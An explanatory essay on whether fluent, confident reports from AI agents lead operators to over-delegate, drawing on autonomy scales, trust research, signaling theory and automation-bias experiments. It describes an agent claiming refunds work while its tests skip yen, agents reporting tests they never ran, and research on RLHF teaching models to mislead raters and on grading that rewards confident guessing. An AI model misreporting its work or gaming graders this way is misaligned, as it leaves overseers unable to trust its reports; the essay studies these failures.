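# Fluent language as a misleading signal of competence in autonomous agents

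## The question and the terms needed to ask it

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that carries out a task in many steps by taking actions such as editing files, running programs or sending messages. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so they also describe their work in ordinary prose, with a plan at the start, comments along the way and a report at the end. A person with no time to inspect the work can still read this description. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long asked why people rely on automation too much or too little. For agents that write well, part of that question is whether articulate, confident prose leads people to leave an agent unsupervised when its past performance does not justify it.

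Suppose an engineer at an online shop uses a coding agent to maintain the shop's software. The agent's first twelve jobs are small changes to the checkout page, each with a clear plan and a tidy summary. The engineer checks every line and finds nothing wrong. After the twelfth job, the engineer starts reading only the summaries, then lets changes go live without approval. The next job is to fix a rounding error in refunds. The agent writes a clear four-step plan, then reports that refunds now work in every currency the shop accepts and that all tests pass. The tests do pass, but none of them involves Japanese yen, which has no equivalent of cents, and customers in Japan receive a hundred times what the shop owes them.

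Twelve clean changes are some evidence of reliability, though weaker than they feel. An agent that fails at one change in ten will get through twelve in a row about 28% of the time. Besides that record the engineer had the prose, and the worry is that the prose did a good part of the persuading. Spelled out, the worry is an argument with four premises:

1. Fluent and confident language makes an agent seem more competent.
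2. Fluency and confidence carry little information about whether this agent will succeed at this task.
3. The more competent an agent seems, the more autonomy people grant it.
4. Review and experience do not correct the error.

Conclusion: people give articulate agents more autonomy than the agents' reliability warrants.

Fluency here means how well formed, coherent and easy to follow the language is, whether or not it is true. Expressed confidence is the certainty that tone, wording or a stated probability conveys. A report can be fluent and still express many doubts.

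The argument needs all four premises, and each is an empirical claim. If agents that write clearly also succeed more often, a reader has good reason to trust them more. If company rules fix what an agent may do, the engineer's impression of it doesn't affect its permissions. And if mistakes are quick and easy to notice, the engineer turns approvals back on after the first bad refund. The fourth premise therefore has to explain why people miss or discount the evidence. One possible explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for other evidence.

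Even if all four premises are true, they imply that good prose increases an agent's autonomy, but not how much autonomy the agent had to begin with. An operator (the person or organisation that decides what an agent may do and how closely to watch it) might start by supervising an agent far more than its record calls for. A persuasive report could then lead the operator to roughly the right level of supervision.

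Whether an engineer should review an agent's changes depends on how long reviews and repairs take, as well as on how reliable the agent is. Suppose a review takes half an hour and catches every fault, and a fault that slips through takes twenty hours to fix. If the agent fails at 10% of changes, skipping a review saves half an hour but loses two hours on average. If it fails at 1%, the expected loss is twelve minutes, so reviewing wastes time. An engineer who thinks the agent fails at 1% of changes when it fails at 10% will stop reviewing and lose an average of an hour and a half per change.

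### Autonomy as a ladder

Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person must approve or review its actions. Engineers were grading it long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea machines, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user. They use the same request to illustrate all five, a question about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

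| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user about direction and sources. The user can request changes but may have no way to take control. |
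| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it needs something like a password, or a sign-off on a consequential step. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can watch a log and press an emergency off-switch. |

"Operator" at level 1 has a narrower sense than usual: it means a user who steers the work by hand.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. In their example, the model, the tools and the computer stay the same at every level, and only the user's part changes. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Not every scale separates the two. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, notes that in a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, the levels of autonomy correlate with how general the system's abilities are. The separation matters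 for the third premise because it means that somebody chooses the level of autonomy. An impression could sway that choice, so it makes sense to ask what the choice is based on.

Agents on the market already range from level 1 to level 5. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) graded 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Business platforms kept people closely involved during setup, but the agents then often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change. One product can span several levels. ChatGPT Agent could answer questions and act on websites in the same chat window, and Staufer and colleagues point out that users may not anticipate which requests will lead to real actions.

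An agent's level of autonomy can also rise without anyone changing a setting. An approver who clicks "yes" without reading is effectively an observer, and Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the open problems of level 4. The engineer in the refund case was already effectively an observer when reading only the summaries.

Higher levels of autonomy require more reliability, because fewer people can catch a mistake before it takes effect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest. It may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its output but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

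### Trust, reliance and delegation

In everyday speech, trusting an agent covers both thinking well of it and letting it work unsupervised. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They define trust as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and circumstances determine whether the person acts on that intention. Trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, since a person may trust an automated system but lack the time to engage it. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. A questionnaire about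 trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

Lee and See consider trust good when it matches a system's capability. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do and can lead to misuse. They cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust falls short of capability and leads people to reject useful automation, as some paper-mill workers did with automated controllers. Trust can also be too general. Lee and See use "specificity" for how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. The engineer's trust had little specificity, since the engineer took twelve good changes to a checkout page as a reason to leave refunds unchecked.

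There is experimental evidence that people do this. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time at grammar checking, 60% at travel planning and 90% at questions about images. Participants carried beliefs over between tasks, so those whose belief in the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task tended to start the next three to four points higher. Although they saw the correct answer after every question, participants moved their beliefs within a task only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, prescribes. This gives some support to the fourth premise, under more favorable conditions than most operators have.

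Biswas and colleagues also distinguish consultation from delegation. A person who consults an AI asks for ideas but makes the final decision, while a person who delegates lets the AI decide. In their experiment, the choice to delegate depended mainly on how accurate participants believed the AI was, as the third premise predicts. But each choice concerned a single answer with a modest bonus at stake, so the result may not apply to an agent with access to someone's email.

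In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. For each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the agent had done and how much they wanted it to ask first. When the agent checked which file to submit for a course, students rated its success at 4.80 and their wish for it to ask first at 2.40. When it wrote and sent an email to a professor, the ratings were 3.70 and 4.65. Most students thought the email was adequate, but all twenty objected that the agent sent it without a confirmation step, including one who had told it to send the email. People can therefore be satisfied with an agent's work and still not want it to act without approval. The comparison is imperfect because students also rated the email lower as a piece of work, but it gives reason to doubt that users grant autonomy in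 proportion to perceived competence.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is accepting an AI's output or action when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. The table shows the four possible outcomes and the percentage of all trials that ended in each, from an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) where the AI's advice was right 75% of the time.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
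|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance: 54.2% | Underreliance: 20.8% |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance: 15.3% | Appropriate rejection: 9.7% |

Participants could barely tell right advice from wrong. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, which can be read as either too much trust or too little. They accepted 61% of the wrong advice, but because 75% of all the advice was right, they also rejected more right advice than wrong in total. Accepting everything would have been appropriate in 75% of trials, whereas participants responded appropriately in 64%.

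Underreliance on AI can be more common than overreliance. In the question-answering games of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from a correct AI answer, while wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. We cannot safely assume that people generally defer too much to AI, which is why the starting level of autonomy matters to the argument.

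The table also doesn't show why a person accepted the advice. Someone who agrees with correct advice may have judged it well or may already have held the same view. Raees and Papangelis report that most of the experiments they reviewed deal with this by recording the person's own answer before showing the AI's. That method is hard to apply to agents, because an engineer who hands a refund fix to an agent has usually not written a version of it first.

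### Calibration and discrimination

If an agent's confidence showed which jobs needed checking, an operator could check only those instead of all or none. Lee and See use "calibration" to describe a person's trust. For an agent, it means that stated confidence matches the actual rate of success; for example, about 80% of the jobs on which the agent states 80% confidence succeed. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, which for stated confidence means higher figures on successes than on failures.

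An agent that does ten tasks, states 70% confidence on each, and succeeds at seven is perfectly calibrated. But it has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same for successes and failures, so an operator who wants to find the three failures must still review all ten tasks.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate across groups of tasks with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A perfect ECE is 0. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half, as in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026). A perfect AUROC is 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The ten-task agent has an ECE of 0 because its stated confidence of 70% matches its success rate. Its AUROC is 0.5 because it states the same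 confidence on every task, so all 21 pairings of its seven successes with its three failures are ties.

If the agent instead reported 95% confidence on the seven successes and 92% on the three failures, AUROC would rise to 1, and an operator who learned to check everything below 94% would catch every failure. But with all ten tasks in one group, ECE would worsen to 0.24, because the agent's confidence would average about 94% while it succeeded on only 70% of the tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a milder version of this pattern in real agents, whose confidence helped to rank actions but was too high to interpret as a probability.

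The second premise refers to "this agent" and "this task", so it is mostly a claim about discrimination. If an agent's closing reports sound equally assured after good work and bad, their tone predicts success with an AUROC of 0.5, regardless of the agent's overall success rate.

Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination, because anyone with a record of an agent's past results can rescale its estimates. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate whether finished code changes were correct on 100 software tasks. The estimates were far too high. Rescaling cut the ECE of one model, GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.42 to 0.01. Its AUROC was 0.58, with a margin of error that included 0.5, and rescaling cannot raise AUROC if it keeps the estimates in the same order. Rabanser and colleagues also saw the two properties diverge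 across 15 models. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on customer-service tasks but barely changed on GAIA, a test of general assistant work, where some of the newest models did worse.

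## When fluent language is evidence of competence

A well-written report should raise an operator's opinion of an agent only if the agent writes well more often after succeeding than after failing. This follows from Bayes' rule, under which an observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Even if competent speakers usually sound articulate, fluency is evidence of competence only if incompetent speakers sound articulate less often.

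Suppose a manager is hiring a contractor for a job that 35% of applicants could do well, and that 80% of the competent applicants sound articulate, compared with 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 applicants, 350 are competent, and 280 of those sound articulate. Of the other 650, 195 sound articulate. So 280 of the 475 articulate applicants are competent, and when an applicant sounds articulate, the manager should raise the estimated chance that they are competent from 35% to about 59%.

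Now suppose the manager gives 1,000 jobs to an agent that succeeds at 35% of them, and whose reports sound articulate after 99% of its successes and 98% of its failures. The manager receives about 347 articulate reports on successes and 637 on failures. A job with an articulate report therefore still has about a 35% chance of having succeeded.

| | Contractor | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of competence or success beforehand | 35% | 35% |
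| Sounds articulate if competent or successful | 80% | 99% |
| Sounds articulate if not | 30% | 98% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.67 | 1.01 |
| Chance after an articulate performance | 59% | 35% |
| Chance after an inarticulate performance | 13% | 21% |

The likelihood ratio is the second row divided by the third. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so a ratio near 1 barely changes the odds, however impressive the prose. Articulateness has an AUROC of 0.75 for the contractors and 0.505 for the agent. The last row shows an exception: a garbled report from this agent would be a real warning, but only about one job in sixty would produce one.

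With these invented numbers, a manager who reads the agent's report as if a contractor had written it will put the chance of success at 59% when it is 35%. The manager's reasoning is sound, but it uses a ratio that is right for people and wrong for this agent.

The mistake grows if the manager treats three articulate reports as three separate pieces of evidence. With a ratio of 2.67 for each, the estimate rises from 35% to 91%. Counting the reports separately would be a mistake even with a contractor, because someone who writes one articulate report will probably write others.

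### Why the signal works among people

Explaining a job well often takes some of the knowledge needed to do it, which is one reason articulate people are more often competent. Another is that explaining a job well is harder for people who are less able to do it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) analysed employers who cannot observe applicants' productivity before hiring and must rely on visible attributes. He calls the attributes that applicants can acquire at a cost, such as education, signals. His central condition is that a signal separates able applicants from less able ones only if it costs the less able more.

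In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they would get without it. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers get the education, so employers see their belief that it indicates productivity confirmed and keep paying more for it. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units has this effect, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in the example.

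If a unit of education cost both groups only 0.1, everyone would get educated and finish with 1.85. Employers would soon find that educated workers were no better than average.

Something similar seems to have happened to written job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online market for short-term work, and scored how closely each worker's proposal was tailored to the job. Before language models came into wide use, a one standard deviation increase in tailoring improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion among the workers hired. In proposals written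 with the platform's own AI tool, more tailoring was associated with less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with no written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Because these figures come from a model, they indicate how much the signal had helped able workers but do not measure actual hiring after 2023.

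Employers did notice the change. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52% after Freelancer.com introduced its writing tool in April 2023. The drop appeared within the first month and was larger among employers who had hired recently. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the platform, rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or in the share of jobs completed.

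This counts against the fourth premise, that experience does not correct the error. Once well-written letters became easy to produce, employers quickly gave them less weight and turned to track records. But employers had an advantage over most operators. The average job drew about fifty bids, so an employer could see dozens of suddenly well-tailored letters side by side. An engineer with one coding agent reads one report at a time and has little to compare it with.

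Spence's condition fails almost completely for agents. Generating a tidy summary of a refund fix takes about the same amount of computation whether or not the fix works.

### How a novice judges an expert

Even when talking takes little effort, a speaker's arguments might reveal expertise if other people can challenge them. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who must choose between two disagreeing experts in a field where the novice has no opinions worth relying on. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals by third parties, signs of bias, and track records.

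The arguments are hard to use directly because many of the statements in them are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. But he thinks a novice can still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts everything the other offers, and the other never replies, a novice who can't assess the rebuttals can still infer that the first expert probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect argumentative justification. It is an inference to the best explanation, since superior knowledge would explain the one-sided debate.

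Goldman accepts that quick, smooth answers may also suggest mastery, but he calls this sign far more tenuous because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give the same impression. Citing Scott Brewer, he adds that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as in adversarial court systems.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks Goldman concedes too little. He argues that winning the exchange shows familiarity with the issues and rhetorical skill, which both scientists and industry spokespeople have. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. In Bayesian terms, his claim is that the likelihood ratio falls to about 1 or below once both sides have prepared. That seems right for public disputes such as the one over climate change, his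 main example. Goldman's sign still has some value when one speaker hasn't prepared at all and stumbles.

Language models are always prepared in this sense. They have learned from enormous amounts of text in which people explain and defend things, and that training explains a smooth answer just as well as knowledge of the particular job would. Usually nobody argues against an agent's report either, so the reader doesn't see the exchange of rebuttals that Goldman's inference depends on.

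Another of Goldman's examples fits agents better. A person sitting in a parked car with eyes closed hears someone describe the passing traffic, and has some reason to believe the descriptions. Then the listener opens their eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The descriptions are as vivid as before, but the listener no longer has that reason to believe them. An operator is in the same position after opening an agent's log and seeing that the agent never ran the tests it reported on.

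Levy doubts that any of Goldman's criteria can help a novice who has no trustworthy source to start from. Operators are usually in a better position. Someone who knows nothing about payment software can still issue a test refund in yen and see how much arrives.

### Language skill and task skill

In people, speaking well and thinking well do not always go together. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence from neuroscience. Some people with global aphasia, a severe loss of language usually caused by a stroke, can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. In brain scans, the areas that respond when someone reads a sentence do not respond when the same person solves a maths problem or works through a computer program.

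Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, for instance that "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" needs "are" even though "bedroom" is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, and an understanding of the situation and other people. They call it a fallacy to assume that anything good at language must be good at thought.

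Formal and functional competence developed differently in language models. According to Mahowald and colleagues, models reached strong formal competence at around the scale of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and then levelled off at a high standard. Functional competence improved less evenly, and developers increasingly turned to specialised training and external tools to raise it. Mahowald and colleagues judged it patchy in 2024, and models have become far more capable since then. But the argument about fluency holds even if models reason well, as long as their grammar stays near-perfect while their success varies from one task to the next.

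Fluency, as defined earlier, also includes coherence, which language models learned to produce somewhat later than grammatical sentences. GPT-2 continued the phrase "The meaning of life is" with grammatical sentences that made little sense together, while the continuations from GPT-3 and GPT-4 could pass for a person's answer. In 2019, a reader could still spot a weak model by its rambling.

### What training rewards

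Training helps explain why a model's mistakes read as well as its correct answers. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this produces errors even if every document is accurate. The paper proves that if a model could not reliably sort valid statements from plausible false ones, it would also generate false ones, at a rate at least roughly twice its sorting error.

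The size of the sorting error depends on the subject. A model learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns that recur everywhere, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, and it will state the wrong dates in fluent sentences.

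Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but the usual way of grading models works against this. Kalai and colleagues compare it to an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and each can answer 60 questions correctly without guessing. Model A leaves the other 40 blank. Model B guesses on them and gets 10 right. B scores 70 to A's 60, despite giving 30 confident wrong answers.

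*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four leading models, which was to generate two answers and abstain if they disagreed. Both errors and accuracy fell for every model, so a developer who picked models by accuracy alone would have rejected the remedy.

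Penalizing wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of one point, Model B in the example above would drop to 40 and score below A. With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that the test measures whether a model is more cautious when the penalty is higher.

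Most of this research concerns expressed confidence more than fluency, and it tests short questions instead of long jobs. But pass-or-fail tests for agents have the same problem. An agent that fails to fix refunds scores zero whether it reports success or warns that it never tested refunds in yen, so the score gives it no incentive to include the warning.

Human ratings are another possible cause. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, this training could reward sounding right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to questions about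 long stories, and ten students ten minutes to judge each computer program. After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In one of the two story experiments, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before the training.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was for a while the standard evidence that ordinary training makes models more misleading, but it has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that scored the answers never saw the stories. Neither model had much chance to learn which answers were correct, which left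 persuasion to learn instead.

Chandna and his co-authors then reran one of the two story experiments with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, where guessing would give 50%, and they saw no sign that the model was gaming its score. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the gaming did not return. They didn't repeat the human judgments or rerun the programming experiment, which had milder versions of the same fault. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users.

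So the 2024 result is poor evidence about what standard training does. The corrected experiment suggests that the risk depends on whether the grader can check the work. A grader with all the relevant information rewards correct answers more than answers that only sound correct.

### Better models often write better

One objection to the second premise is that fluency and reliability have improved together. Today's models write better than those of 2019 and also succeed at far more tasks, so good prose seems to be a sign of a good model.

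Fluent language can be evidence of competence when the reader doesn't know which agent wrote it. Suppose an old agent writes well on 60% of jobs and succeeds at 30%, while a new one writes well on 99% and succeeds at 80%. Suppose also that, for each agent, the quality of the prose is unrelated to whether the job succeeded. A reader who thinks either agent is equally likely to have done a job should expect success 55% of the time. A well-written report makes the new agent the more likely author, which raises the estimate to 61%.

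An operator normally knows which agent did the job. With the new agent, the right estimate stays at 80% after reading the report. The prose was informative only because it helped to identify the model, which the operator could do by looking at the name. Fluency does correlate with competence across models, but that can't help the engineer decide which of one agent's changes to check.

Prose is becoming less useful even for choosing between models. If both agents in the example wrote well on 99% of jobs, a well-written report would leave the reader's estimate at 55%. Models are moving towards this case, since weak and strong ones now both write grammatical, coherent text, a levelling-off described by Mahowald and colleagues.

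The objection is stronger when the job itself is to write. Spence noted that an attribute can be a signal for some types of job and not for others. If an agent's task is to draft an apology to customers who received the wrong refund, clear and well-formed prose is part of doing the task properly, and the operator can see it directly. The operator still can't tell from the style whether the refund amounts in the letter are correct.

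Some agents may also write worse when a job is going badly, becoming vague or contradicting themselves. The quality of their prose would then be evidence of how a particular job is going, but this has to be measured for each agent and type of task.

### Readers are not simply gullible

The first premise faces a different objection, that people are harder to fool than the argument assumes. In 2010, Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues used the term epistemic vigilance for the capacities that protect people from being misinformed by others. Levy cites their work to support the point that people do not accept testimony automatically, but respond to signs that a speaker is unreliable. The employers on Freelancer.com, for example, gave tailored letters less weight within a month of the writing tool's arrival.

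Levy also notes that vigilance filters out some bad testimony, but enough gets through that people remain badly divided over which experts to trust. How well vigilance works on agents probably depends on whether the reader checks what a report claims or reacts to how it comes across.

Judging an agent by how it writes is the weaker protection against its mistakes. Hesitation, muddle and vagueness are useful warnings about people because they tend to appear when someone lacks the knowledge or skill they need. People also tend to assume that a confident speaker is knowledgeable, a habit known as the confidence heuristic. But even a reader who is alert to all of this can't detect an agent's failures from its language if they read like its successes. Mahowald and colleagues write that our heuristics for language come from experience with other humans and fail with language models.

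Checking content doesn't depend on those heuristics, but it can miss errors if the check is weak. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues checked content by writing and running an average of 2.4 small tests per program, mostly with simple inputs. Training had rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available for each problem. The students accepted 18 percentage points more of the wrong programs written after training than of those written before it, and some of the wrong programs passed every test the students had written. Faults in the setup may have inflated that number, but the difficulty would remain in a better experiment, because a quick check mostly catches the kinds of error that people think to look for.

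The engineer in the refund case had a similar problem. The claim that all tests passed was true, so rerunning them would not have revealed the fault. To catch it, the engineer had to ask which currencies the tests covered, and nothing in the report's tone would have prompted that question.

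## Automation bias and complacency

People also miss the mistakes of machines that don't write reports. People relied too heavily on alarms and autopilots long before machines could hold a conversation, so when someone does the same with an articulate agent, its language is only one possible cause.

### Two kinds of error

Automation bias includes failing to look beyond an automated aid for other evidence and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), discounting information that contradicts the aid. Complacency is a decline in monitoring when automation seems to work. Researchers usually measure it by checking whether people detect fewer malfunctions when a machine does a job than when they do it by hand. They need this comparison because people also miss things when working by hand.

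Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to respond to a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The engineer in the refund case made an error of commission by accepting the agent's claim that refunds worked in every currency, and an error of omission by overlooking the missing yen test, which the report never mentioned.

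A person who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone, so not every such error is automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone first judged correctly and then changed their answer to match a wrong output. For errors of omission, a comparison group that works without the aid serves the same purpose.

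### A flight simulator and a fire alarm

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) used such a comparison group in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a desktop simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

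Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

The aid's messages told students what had happened and what to do, but gave no reasons. If people accepted 65% of an articulate agent's mistakes, that figure alone would not be evidence that they did so because of its language. An experiment on the effect of language has to compare agents that are equally accurate but express themselves differently.

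The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. In Lee and See's terms, they trusted it slightly too little, yet they still relied on it when it was wrong. Students who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This complicates the third premise, because people can stop monitoring a machine without overestimating it.

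Across all 100 events, the students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 on average and those without it to 83.7. The aided students gave 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 routine events and 6.2 fewer on the twelve events on which the aid failed. Skitka and her co-authors summarise the result by saying that people without the aid did better, which is true only of those twelve events. The students would have been better off without the aid if a mistake on one of the twelve did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a routine mistake.

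Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested how people respond to a robot in an emergency after seeing it fail (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led volunteers to a conference room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, it performed badly on the way, for example by going into the wrong room and circling twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing its lit arms towards an exit at the back of the building, and all 26 followed it instead of heading for the marked doorway they had come in by.

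Further tests brought the total to 42 volunteers. Some followed the robot even after an experimenter told them it had broken down. Volunteers questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot perform badly, so the result is less decisive than it sounds. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, 13 in a row would follow it about 5% of the time. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette and colleagues also considered other explanations. The volunteers may have sensed that they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did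 stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes.

### Where attention goes

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias both depend on attention. Someone with several tasks pays less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling, which leaves more for the others. This usually works, and each uneventful hour makes it seem safer to continue. Operators may then miss a failure because they don't look at the relevant gauge, or because they look without taking in the reading. They may also notice evidence that contradicts the machine and discount it.

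The attention account explains why complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for people's attention. It also fits the review's evidence that people monitor a machine much better when its reliability varies over time than when it stays constant. The engineer's twelve clean changes were the kind of steady record that encourages people to monitor less closely. The account fits one result from the flight experiment less well. If the aid had freed up attention for the joystick task, the aided students should have followed the target more accurately, but they did not, and they reported working just as hard as the other group.

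Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. In one experiment, all the pilots followed a false alert to shut down an engine, though they insisted in interviews that they would not follow such an alert. Practice does not reliably cure complacency either, perhaps because the machine usually works properly during practice.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Skitka's follow-up experiment with 144 students mostly supports this, though training did help with one kind of error. Some students worked alone and others in pairs, and half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. The students also received one of three kinds of training:

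| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| Students must check it | 3.31 |
| Students must check it, and learn about omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Only the third kind of training clearly reduced errors of commission, and students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The "Verify" prompt and the second crew member made no difference. Nothing that Skitka tried reduced errors of omission, probably because people can check a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to look for an event that the aid misses. Training engineers to question an agent's claims may therefore do little to help them notice what its report leaves out.

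### When AI advice replaces "I don't know"

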